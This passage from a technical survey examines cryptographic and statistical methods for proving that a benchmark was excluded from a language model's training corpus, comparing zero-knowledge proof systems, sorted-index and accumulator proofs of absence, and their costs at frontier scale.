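The paper describes its system as about a thousand times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Its figures for the smallest model suggest a lower ratio, with proving about 140 times slower than an ordinary step of 0.89 seconds, or about 310 times slower with the commitments. Even at 140 times slower, a fine-tuning run that normally takes an hour would need almost six days of proving.

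In VeriLoRA's formal protocol, the trainer commits to the original weights and the starting values of the correction, but the listed commitments don't include the dataset. This gap matters more for contamination than VeriLoRA's speed does. The verifier learns that some hidden text, which could be B, leads to the new weights when the trainer applies the correct procedure. To close the gap, the trainer would have to commit to each batch and prove that it belongs to the declared corpus.

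*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* claims to provide proofs of fine-tuning that cover a committed dataset, the selection of each batch and the updates. It folds the proofs for all the steps into one of about 4 to 6 MB. It reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on sequences of 2,048 tokens, several times faster than VeriLoRA. These figures are self-reported in a preprint, and the summary of results doesn't give the model's size, so they are weak evidence that a trainer could prove the fine-tuning of a large model this quickly.

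*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also lets the trainer prove that it stayed within a quota for each data source. A leaderboard could require a quota of zero for a source labelled "benchmark B", but this wouldn't exclude a forum thread that contains B's questions and is labelled "web pages".

Any proof of fine-tuning also leaves open whether the original model had trained on B, so that model needs its own proof.

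| System | Model | What it proves | Commits to the training data | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole run | Yes | About an hour, plus under 10 minutes |
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Neural network, 10 million weights | Every step | Yes | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | Every step, in one proof | Yes | 15 minutes per step |
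| Tan and colleagues | Convex models only | The model is close to the optimum | Yes | Doesn't grow with the number of steps |
| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | LoRA updates from committed starting weights | Not in the formal protocol | 122–249 seconds per step on one text |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language models | LoRA updates, in one proof | Yes | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
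| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Language models, up to 13 billion weights | The model's loss on chosen text | No | 41–131 seconds per text at 1.1–13 billion weights |

None of these systems has proved the full training of a language model, and a frontier training run is far larger than anything in the table.

### A proof about the finished model

The name zkLLMPoT includes the abbreviation for "proof of training", but in Peng and colleagues' terms the system belongs to verifiable testing. It works as follows:

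1. The trainer and verifier agree on the model's architecture and a way of scoring it, normally the loss.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. The verifier chooses some text and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on that text and proves that the committed weights give the stated loss.

The trainer can't adjust the model to suit the text, because it committed to the weights first. The proof covers only one pass through the model, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

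Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added the results, estimating some values from measurements at other sizes, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

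The proof doesn't cover the corpus, so a trainer who used B can produce one as easily as a trainer who didn't. It can still help in a dispute about contamination, even if the developer offers the model only through an online service, because it would tie a surprising result to a particular set of committed weights. The developer couldn't then claim that another version had produced the result.

The verifier can also look for signs of memorization without seeing the weights. Liang and colleagues note that an unusually low loss on a text is a common sign that a model trained on it. They also describe a fairness score that compares the loss on two groups of texts. A verifier could use this score to compare B's published questions with unpublished rewrites of them. If the model predicted the published wording much better, that would be good evidence of contamination. For 1,000 questions and 1,000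 rewrites, proving each loss separately for the 13-billion-weight model would take about three days on one chip.

As with the canaries described earlier, a small difference wouldn't clear the trainer. The test also uses up the rewrites, because the trainer has to see them to make the proof. The trainer can't change the model it has already committed to, but it could train the next one on those questions.

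zkLLMPoT could also be used to repeat Choi and colleagues' memorization test on secret checkpoints. It can prove statements about two committed models, such as the same model before and after a stretch of training. The verifier could pick documents declared for that stretch and check that the loss fell more on them than on unseen text. Nobody has reported trying this. Like the original test, it would miss small additions of undeclared data.

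### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the trainer in the running example had enough compute to prove every step of the run, from random starting weights to the released model, with a seed it couldn't choose. The proof would establish the second link, that the weights came from the committed corpus and nothing else. The trainer would still have to connect the proof to the first link, because the root it logged in January is probably a Merkle root made with an ordinary hash function, whereas most of these proofs use polynomial commitments. It would have to prove that both commitments are to the same documents in the same order, or it could log one corpus and train on another.

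Even then, the model could be contaminated, because the proof would still be valid if the committed corpus contained B's questions. Keeping the corpus secret makes contamination harder to discover, because B's author can't search it. Melissaris and colleagues note that a trainer has to combine the proof of training with another proof about the data to show that it excluded certain content.

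## Proving that the benchmark is absent from the committed corpus

Suppose the trainer logged its corpus root in January, when benchmark B had already been on the web for a year, so the dates can't rule out that the corpus contains B. B's author sends the trainer all 1,000 questions and asks for proof that none of them is in the committed corpus. The trainer agrees to answer but won't reveal the corpus.

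A membership proof needs only 34 hashes, but an ordinary Merkle tree keeps documents in training order, so a benchmark question could be at any leaf. To prove that the question is absent, the trainer would have to account for all 10 billion leaves. Opening 99% of them would still leave 100 million documents unchecked.

The trainer can get around this by building an index in which each item has only one possible place. It can also prove in zero knowledge that a search of the whole corpus found nothing.

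### A sorted tree by hand

The toy tree described earlier had four documents with hashes 12, 85, 40 and 63, and a root of 20. Sorting the hashes and combining them by the same rule (3 times the left plus 7 times the right, keeping the last two digits) gives a different tree:

```
              36
           /      \
        16          84
       /  \        /  \
     12    40    63    85
```

Suppose one of B's questions has the hash 50. In a sorted tree, it could only be between 40 and 63, so the trainer gives the verifier those two leaves with their membership proofs. For 40, the verifier combines 12 and 40 to get 16, then 16 and 84 to get the root, 36. For 63, the verifier combines 63 and 85 to get 84, then 16 and 84 to get 36 again. The proofs also show that 40 is the second leaf and 63 the third, so the tree has no leaf with the hash 50.

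A real tree would have a dummy leaf at each end, so that every possible hash falls between two neighbours. For 10 billion documents, each proof of absence takes about 2.2 kB, and the proofs for all of B take about 2.2 MB in total.

Each proof reveals the hashes of two of the trainer's documents. The trainer can't salt these hashes, because B's author has to be able to work out where a question belongs. To keep the hashes hidden, the trainer can prove in zero knowledge that it knows two neighbouring leaves, one below 50 and one above it.

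### Tying the index to the corpus

The gap between 40 and 63 is evidence that the question is absent only if all the leaves are in sorted order. Suppose the corpus does contain the question, as leaf 50, and the trainer arranges the leaves as 40, 63, 50, 85, which gives a root of 98. The trainer can still prove that 40 and 63 are neighbours, and a verifier who sees only those two leaves will accept the false claim that the question is absent.

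The trainer could also sort the leaves correctly but leave the question out of the index. The January root, 20, covers the documents in training order, and the sorted tree's root is 36. A verifier can't tell from those two numbers whether the trees contain the same documents.

To close both gaps, the trainer proves in zero knowledge that each leaf in the index is larger than the one before, and that the index is a rearrangement of the original list. To prove the rearrangement, the trainer commits to both lists, and the verifier then picks a random number, say 100. The trainer subtracts each hash from 100 and multiplies the results. In training order, this gives 88 × 15 × 60 × 37 = 2,930,400. The sorted list gives the same product because it has the same factors. If the trainer had swapped the document with hash 40 for a harmless one with hash 41 in the sorted list, that list's product would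 have been 2,881,560.

Two different lists can give the same product for a few values of the random number. With 10 billion documents and a number chosen from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, the chance of choosing one of those values is less than one in 10⁶⁶.

The trainer has to prove the link between the two trees only once per corpus, and can then answer questions about any number of benchmarks with little computation. Attestation by protected hardware could establish that link with much less computation than a cryptographic proof.

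### Empty slots and accumulators

Another kind of tree has a slot for every possible hash. With two-digit hashes there would be 100 slots, of which 12, 40, 63 and 85 would be full. To prove that the question with hash 50 is absent, the trainer opens slot 50 and shows that it is empty. The leaves can't be out of order, because the verifier knows which slot to check. With SHA-256 there would be 2²⁵⁶ slots, but the trainer doesn't have to store the empty ones, since all empty branches of the same height have the same hash.

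Sharma uses a related construction called zero-knowledge sets, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian invented, to check a company's training records against a bank's list of authorised records. Each check adds 20 KB to the proof and takes 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the size of the dataset. If proving that an item is absent from a corpus took the same space and time, proving it for all of B would take about 20 MB and 4.5 seconds.

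A cryptographic accumulator uses arithmetic instead of a tree. The trainer assigns each document a prime number by a public rule. Suppose three documents have the primes 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 105. The trainer calculates 2¹⁰⁵, divides it by 55 and publishes the remainder, 32.

Suppose one of B's questions has the prime 11. Because 11 doesn't divide 105, the trainer can find whole numbers, here 2 and 19, for which 2 × 105 − 19 × 11 = 1. It sends the verifier the number 2 and the remainder of 2¹⁹, which is 28. The verifier checks that 32² and 28¹¹ × 2 leave the same remainder, 34. If 11 had been one of the documents' primes, the product would have been a multiple of 11, and so would any sum of multiples of 11 and the product. No such sum could equal 1, so the trainer would have had no such numbers to send.

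A real accumulator divides by a number of about 2,048 bits, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows those primes can forge proofs, so someone other than the trainer has to generate the number and then destroy the primes. A proof of absence is only about 290 bytes. However, if each of 10 billion documents is assigned a 256-bit prime, the product of those primes is 320 GB long. Raising a number to that power takes about 2.6 trillion squarings, or a month at a million per second.

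With an accumulator or a tree of slots, the trainer doesn't have to prove that the documents are sorted, but it still has to prove that it included every document in the corpus.

### A search inside a zero-knowledge proof

The trainer can avoid a separate index by proving that it ran a search program on the corpus. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a general protocol for this, ZKAudit. After the trainer publishes a proof of training, an outsider sends the trainer a function of the data and weights, such as "count the documents that contain a question from B". The trainer runs the function, publishes the result, and proves that it used the committed data.

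For B, the program would read every document, check that together they produce the January root, compare each one with the 1,000 questions and return the number of matches. The trainer has no index to falsify, and the two sides can agree on any definition of a match. But the trainer has to prove a new search of all 15 trillion tokens for each new benchmark, whereas a sorted index takes a lot of computation to prove once and very little for each benchmark after that.

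Repeated audits also leak information, even with a perfect zero-knowledge proof, because the results reveal something about the corpus. A newspaper could submit its own articles as a "benchmark" and learn whether the trainer had used them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a trainer may refuse to run a function that reveals the training data. But if a trainer proves absence for 999 questions and refuses to answer about the last one, the refusal probably reveals that the last one is in the corpus.

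### Matching parts of documents

An index of whole documents would miss benchmark questions quoted in a forum thread, so the trainer has to index smaller units, such as Liu and Sharma's overlapping 32-token windows.

A corpus has almost as many windows as tokens, so 15 trillion 32-byte hashes would take up 480 TB, eight times as much as the text. A few dozen hard disks would hold them, and the trainer only has to publish the root. Proving that all 15 trillion entries are correct takes more work than storing them.

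Each 200-token question has 169 windows, so B has 169,000. Proving them all absent with a sorted tree of 44 levels would take about 490 MB.

The trainer can shrink the index by shortening the hashes or by using a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each window in the corpus, the trainer sets several bits to 1, at positions that depend on the window's hash. If any of the bits for one of B's windows is still 0, that window isn't in the corpus, and the trainer can prove this by opening just that bit. If all of them are 1, either the window is in the corpus or it's a false match because other windows set the same bits.

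Sampling shrinks the index further. The trainer could keep only windows whose hash is divisible by 100, and B's author would look up only the windows that meet the same condition.

| Index | Size | Expected false matches among B's windows | Fully copied questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte hashes | 480 TB | Practically none | None |
| 8-byte hashes | 120 TB | 0.14 | None |
| 6-byte hashes | 90 TB | About 8,800 | None |
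| Bloom filter, error rate of one in a million | 54 TB | 0.17 | None |
| Bloom filter, error rate of 1% | 18 TB | About 1,700 | None |
| One window in 100, 32-byte hashes | 4.8 TB | Practically none | 18% |

Short hashes and filters can produce false matches in a clean corpus, but they never miss a copy. Even the 1% filter would be enough to find complete copies, because a clean question would have one or two false matches among its 169 windows, while a copied question would match on all 169. The trainer could also show that a match is false by opening the passage that caused it.

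Sampling can miss a copied question, because 18% of questions have no window that the index keeps. But if a thread quotes forty questions, the index will almost certainly contain windows from some of them. The verifier should add a random number to the hashing rule after the trainer has committed to the corpus. Otherwise, to hide copied questions, the trainer could edit only the windows that the index will keep.

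Sampling whole documents would be far less effective. If only one document contains the questions, the sample would probably miss it, just as spot checks miss a single altered step.

All of these indexes are easy to evade. Replacing every 32nd token of a 200-token question changes only six tokens and leaves no 32-token window intact. Shorter windows would detect more edited copies but would also match more ordinary phrases.

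### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase may share no long window with the original, and a translation almost certainly won't. Rajore and colleagues point out that two multilingual benchmarks, XNLI and MLQA, are translations of tests written in English. A model that saw the English version could give the right answers in another language, even if the translated questions were never in its corpus and a search for them found nothing.

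Rajore and colleagues explain how this could happen but don't measure how much it raises scores. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with copies of the MATH benchmark, the advantage disappeared when they reworded the problems. But those models were small, and larger ones may be better at applying what they learned from one wording to another.

A search for paraphrases has to compare meanings, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a paraphrase has (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a similarity of 0.96. An unrelated passage with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 to the question. With a threshold of 0.9, the search would flag only the paraphrase.

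A trainer can prove the result of such a search in zero knowledge, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did for images. Their copyright audit runs every training image through a neural network and proves that the resulting numbers differ from those of a copyright holder's image. A test on 1,020 photographs of flowers cost $108, or about 10 cents per image, with each image taking roughly five minutes on a rented server.

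The running example has about 75 billion passages of 200 tokens. If auditing each passage cost as much as auditing one of those photographs, the total would be about $8 billion, many times the cost of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that combining repeated steps into one proof would cut their costs by a factor of ten or more, which would bring the total to $800 million or less. Text and images need different networks, so these estimates are rough.

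Matching errors are a problem even if the proof takes little compute. Comparing 75 billion passages with 1,000 questions takes 75 trillion comparisons, so an error rate of one in a billion would wrongly flag 75,000 passages. Many would probably be textbook pages about the same facts as the questions. The trainer therefore couldn't prove that there were no matches, and someone would have to read the flagged passages, or the parties would have to agree on a stricter threshold. A dishonest trainer could also use the public embedding network to test paraphrases of the questions in advance and keep only those that fall below the threshold.

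### Systems that prove exclusion

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2022) shows how a company can prove that a record is absent from its training set by proving that the record is on a list of deleted records. When users ask the company to delete their data, it adds the hashes of their records to this list, which it has committed to, and proves that the list and the training set have no record in common. Proving that a particular record is on the list then takes less than a second.

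In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, whenever a company adds training data, it has to prove that none of the new records is on the list of deleted records. A trainer could apply the same rule to a list of benchmark records, which would keep B out of later rounds of training as well as the original corpus.

However, the protocol would have to define a record differently. Eisenhofer and colleagues attach a user's identifier to each piece of data before hashing it, so the same text under a new identifier counts as a different record. A company could therefore delete a record and add it back under another identifier. The researchers leave this problem out of scope because an honest user might have the same data. A list of benchmark questions should contain hashes of the text alone.

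The largest dataset in their benchmark results has only 554 records with six features each, and proving that a simple model was trained on it took more than 13 minutes.

Work on language models mostly proves something weaker than exclusion. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to link a fine-tuned model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has signed. The provider commits to the change in the model's weights, multiplies that change by vectors derived from the signed description of the dataset, and proves that it calculated the result correctly. They report that this took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples.

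The method is fast because it doesn't prove the training itself. A provider could fine-tune the model on B, multiply the resulting change in the weights by the same vectors, and pass every check. Namazi and colleagues' definition of soundness counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the dataset's description. They also aim to show that the model used the authorised data, which wouldn't rule out its having used other data too.

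*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a proof about whether a text was probably in a model's training data. It uses a test called Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. The trainer proves whether the average is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the average or the model's weights.

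This would let B's author test a secret model, but the cryptography guarantees only that the trainer calculated the result correctly. A low score is weak evidence that B is absent from the corpus, because memorization tests did only slightly better than guessing when Wei and colleagues applied them to questions that a model had seen once.

None of these systems has proved that a benchmark is absent from a language model's pretraining corpus. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes verifiable claims about which data produced a model as a longer-term goal of research on proofs of training. Liu and Sharma come closest, because their exclusion searches work on records of language-model training. However, B's author needs access to hashes of the text to run these searches.

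## The cost of proofs at the scale of frontier training

A proof that a benchmark is absent from the committed corpus is useful only if the trainer can also prove that the corpus produced the released weights. A frontier run can take hundreds of thousands of steps to train a model with 400 billion or more weights. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are therefore practical at that scale only if proving requires much less computation than it does now or the trainer proves much less.

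### Why proving takes so long

AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many proof systems use whole numbers of about 256 bits, as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). If a chip splits each of these into eight 32-bit pieces, multiplying two of them by the school method takes 64 small multiplications, and the chip must then find the remainder when the product is divided by a fixed number. Some newer proof systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, which are faster to multiply, but until very recently proof software did not use the chip's matrix circuits.

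The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues' system for proving low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), allocates a total of about 2.9 TB of memory for one step of a model with 7 billion weights, which take up only 14 GB at two bytes each. The proof fits on an 80 GB chip because the software works through one layer at a time and reuses the memory. If the total grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would be about 170 TB for one step of a 405-billion-weight model on one text.

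The trainer also has to commit to all these values and later open the commitments at points the verifier picks. With one hash-based method, committing to 268 million numbers (only about 1.1 GB of data) and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a fast server processor.

Xia and colleagues timed six proof systems to find out which of these operations takes the most time. When they proved a LoRA step with VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-weight model, opening commitments took 47% of the time for a text of 64 tokens and 26% for 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length, while the time to open those to intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. Table lookups took another 27% to 39% of the total. In other proof systems, different operations took most of the time.

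Because proving time is spread across many operations, speeding up one of them has a limited effect. One design made sumchecks eight times faster on a graphics chip, but complete proofs became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output, and proving time fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. The code they modified accepted proofs even after they altered the model's weights, so a secure version might be slower.

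A lack of memory can prevent a proof from running. Proving a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 56 GB, which was too much for a 40 GB chip, but the proof finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one. A frontier model would need many chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no existing proof system covers training divided among machines.

### From one fine-tuning step to a full run

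Xia and colleagues cite an overhead of about a thousand times the ordinary step for VeriLoRA. Their own tests on the 7-billion-weight model gave higher ratios, from 5,000 for 64 tokens to 11,100 for 2,048. But the 2,048-token proof took 253 seconds, so a ratio of 11,100 implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds. The NVIDIA A100 they used would need about four times as long just to run the model once on that text, even at its maximum speed. The ordinary step in their comparison may therefore have covered only part of the model, which would make the ratio too high. VeriLoRA's published times for a smaller model suggest a ratio of only 140, so a thousand is a reasonable round figure.

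Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and cost roughly $100 million. To estimate the cost of proving such a run, suppose that:

- the overhead stays at a thousand for a larger model and for full training;
- an hour of chip time costs the same for proving as for training;
- the trainer proves every step.

The proof would then cost about $100 billion. Meta trained the model on 16,384 chips. If each performed 400 trillion operations per second, training would take 67 days, and proving on the same chips would take more than 180 years.

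The measured proving times give a similar result without relying on the doubtful ratios. Proving takes 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens with the 7-billion-weight model, or 0.12 seconds per token. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 405-billion-weight model would take about 7 seconds per token. For 15 trillion tokens, proving would take 30 billion chip-hours and cost $60 billion at $2 an hour.

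Both calculations are based on LoRA. Full training changes all the weights at every step, so the trainer would have to prove more and couldn't reuse its commitment to the weights. But a frontier batch contains thousands of texts, which would spread the cost of proofs about the weights over many more tokens. The true cost could therefore be well above or below $100 billion.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported a much higher overhead of about 500,000 times in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At that rate, a proof for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

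Better software and hardware could reduce these figures, but even if proving became a hundred times cheaper, a $100 billion proof would still cost $1 billion, ten times as much as the training. The fastest result that Xia and colleagues list comes from a company, Attestable, whose blog post no independent reviewers have checked. Attestable says it can prove the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one chip. If proving each token took three times as long for training as for output, and proving time again grew with the number of weights, a proof at that speed would cost about $6 billion for a run like Llama 3.1's.

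Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and the largest runs since then have probably used more computation. At the same price per operation, a run ten times as large would cost $1 billion, and proving it at a thousandfold overhead would cost $1 trillion.

### Committing to every step and proving a few

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that these estimates apply only to the way researchers currently build proofs. In their design, the trainer commits to its calculations during the run and proves only the parts that a verifier later selects. They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Nobody has built the full system, which would work as follows:

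1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. The description itself stays secret. The verifier then picks random documents from the dataset, and the trainer proves one complete step on them.
2. During training, the software always adds numbers in the same order, so that a replay gives exactly the same result.
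3. At every step, the trainer computes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer and adds them to a public chain of hashes.
4. A device on the network cables hashes the data that the machines send one another.
5. After the trainer can no longer change the chain, the verifier picks a step, a part of the model and some random values. The trainer repeats that part of the calculation on ordinary chips and proves that the values match the earlier commitments.

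The network device makes it harder to invent commitments for a run that never took place, because the replay also has to reproduce the messages the machines sent. In the stronger version, the verifier owns the device, which only monitors traffic. A weaker version uses a programmable network card that sits in the trainer's machines and signs its hashes, so the verifier has to trust the card's hardware and software.

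The proofs would run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that can prove it ran another program correctly. The virtual machine would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips used, so the trainer wouldn't have to train in whole numbers.

A floating-point number has a sign, a few significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a chip keeps two decimal digits and multiplies 12 × 10² by 34 × 10¹. The exact answer is 408 × 10³, which the chip rounds to 41 × 10⁴. The proof shows that 12 × 34 = 408, that the exponents add up to 3, and that rounding gives 41 with an exponent of 4. The proof system can handle these statements because they involve only whole numbers, and together they establish the same rounded result that the chip produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition in binary would take about 90 basic equations called constraints.

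Checking every multiplication this way would still take far too much computation, so the verifier picks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix in the selected part of the calculation, and the trainer proves only those. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 10²⁰. If only 0.1% were wrong, the verifier would need ten times as many samples for the same assurance. Sampling makes the proof for a full step roughly 100,000 times smaller.

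### Where the 2% to 10% comes from

| Part of the design | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers in a fixed order | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Computing Merkle roots | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software that isn't finished |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Generating proofs | About 0.33% | Estimated for a chosen mix of checks |

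The overhead of adding numbers in a fixed order rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. The test divided training among chips in a way that makes a fixed order easy to maintain, but frontier developers often also split the calculations within each layer among the chips in one machine. With standard software, a fixed order then cuts the speed of communication between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this and expect the effect on total training time to be small.

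For the Merkle roots, they report that a simpler version of the hashing software added 1.6% to 3.3%. Without improvements to that version, the two overheads would total 3.2% to 11.5%. Xia and colleagues describe a related working system that commits to values between blocks of a model during fine-tuning and reruns a random sample of blocks in protected hardware. It added 11% to 36% to training and, with a 14-billion-weight model, stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples.

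The proving costs are the least certain part. They are based on each chip proving a million constraints per second, which the designers say may be optimistic. At that speed, a proof of one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. A proof of one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, would cost about $12. The 0.33% is for a run of 100,000 steps with 10,000 of these small proofs, 600 larger proofs of one to six layers, and ten proofs of full steps.

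The $14,000 estimate is also based on a step that covers 2,048 tokens. The adjustment to each weight is a sum over all the tokens in a batch, so a batch of 16 million tokens would make each sum about 7,800 times as long. Checking the same number of sums would raise the cost of proving a full step to about $3 million, though a verifier might choose to check fewer.

### Finding B among the sampled steps

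If the trainer ran extra steps on B across several machines, the network device would record more exchanges than the declared number of steps, and the verifier could detect the cheating without a cryptographic proof. To avoid this, the trainer would have to use B within a declared step. The device would record those messages too, but the verifier would notice the mismatch only after selecting that step.

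Sampling therefore has the same poor odds as the spot checks discussed earlier. If one step in a run of 100,000 was altered and the verifier asks for ten full steps, it has a one in 10,000 chance of selecting the altered one. The running example has 937,500 steps, so the chance falls to about one in 94,000. The smaller checks would reach more steps, but each covers only part of the calculation and might not involve the text.

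Raising the audit rate would quickly remove the cost advantage. At $14,000 per step, proving 1% of the running example's steps in full would cost about $130 million, more than the training itself. The audit would still miss a single altered step 99% of the time.

The design is much better at detecting large amounts of undeclared data than small amounts. By its formula, if a trainer used 10% more data than it declared, a verifier who checked 49 randomly chosen inputs would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. B makes up one token in 75 million, so for the same chance the verifier would need to check about 345 million inputs, or nearly 370 from every step.

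The verifier can also have trouble checking an old step, because the trainer keeps the weights from only the most recent 100 steps, which take up 81 TB. To answer a challenge about an older step, the trainer has to restart from a saved checkpoint and repeat the run up to that step. Keeping the weights from all 937,500 steps would avoid this but take up 760,000 TB.

Even an honest trainer could fail some checks, because chips occasionally make errors that no one notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If each error affected a different step, a verifier who checked 1% of the steps in full would expect to find one to ten errors in an honest run. A dishonest trainer could blame an altered step on a faulty chip, and the researchers list distinguishing deliberate changes from chip errors as an open problem.

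The trainer could also make promises about the data before the run, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. The proof would check these promises on a random sample of documents. The sample might reveal a corpus full of prohibited material, but it would probably miss a few pages of benchmark questions.

### What remains to be built

The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks. Several of the largest open models work this way, including DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. For the design to cover them, the trainer would also have to commit to and prove which networks process each token.

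The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, and the network device can't monitor traffic between chips in the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that all of these gaps could be filled without a new design. Until someone fills them, a trainer could use the system for the main run of a dense model and still train on B afterwards.

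Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept was possible within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029. They expect specialised chips for verification to take six to ten years. Their forecast depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is proving how a training step calculates its adjustments, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for a language model with at least a million weights. Nobody has done this yet, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

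Other researchers are more cautious about relying on zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes network devices and random samples from committed records, but it prefers to check the samples on computers cut off from outside networks. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. Staffing is another reason to doubt a three-year forecast. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that, as of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the research problems it listed for this kind of verification.

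The table compares these proposals with the methods described in earlier sections. The overheads cover different things, so they don't give a strict ranking.

| Method | Largest model shown | Overhead | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization test, by Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training, before any replays | Statistical, and misses small additions |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time at a 1% audit rate | Random checks of steps, if the recorder resists tampering |
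| *OVIG* | Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million weights trained | 1.28 to 26.8 times the cost of ordinary training, for modelled run lengths | Random audits |
| Protected hardware | 43 billion weights in protected mode, 8 billion with attested fine-tuning | 10–24% for protection, plus up to 2.3% for attesting fine-tuning | Covers every step, if the chips and software are sound |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | Cryptographic, for every step |
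| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights, LoRA only | About a thousand times the ordinary step | Cryptographic for each update, but without a commitment to the data |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per text, however long the run | Cryptographic for the finished model's loss, but not for its training |
| Blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None yet, designed for 405 billion weights | An estimated 2–10% | Cryptographic for random samples of selected steps |

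## Synthetic data, teacher models and reinforcement learning

Even if the trainer could prove every training step and a search of the committed corpus found none of B's questions, the model could still have learned them indirectly. Developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote, and those models may have trained on B. Developers also train a model on its own graded answers, which don't exist until the run is under way. They may also use benchmark scores to decide which version to release.

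### Synthetic text

A developer who needs more text can have a model, called a generator, rewrite web pages as lessons or exercises. If the generator trained on B, some of those exercises may be B's questions with the details changed. Suppose B asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 km at 60 km/h. The generator might write an exercise about a ferry that sails at 8:15 and covers 90 km at 30 km/h, with a full solution. The two texts share no long run of words, so a search for copied text would miss the exercise.

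*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on rewritten web pages. The researchers flagged any document that shared a 10-gram (ten consecutive words or tokens) with a benchmark. In the worst case they flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, and called the contamination negligible. This is good evidence that the generators rarely copied benchmark questions, but it doesn't show how often they reworded them.

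In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded benchmark questions. They used embeddings to find the closest matches in all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, then had another model judge whether each pair posed the same task. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. When they ran the filters that developers report using, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

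Many of these duplicates probably arose without copying. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written. The search is therefore stronger evidence that the filters miss reworded questions than that Olmo 3 learned from leaked tests.

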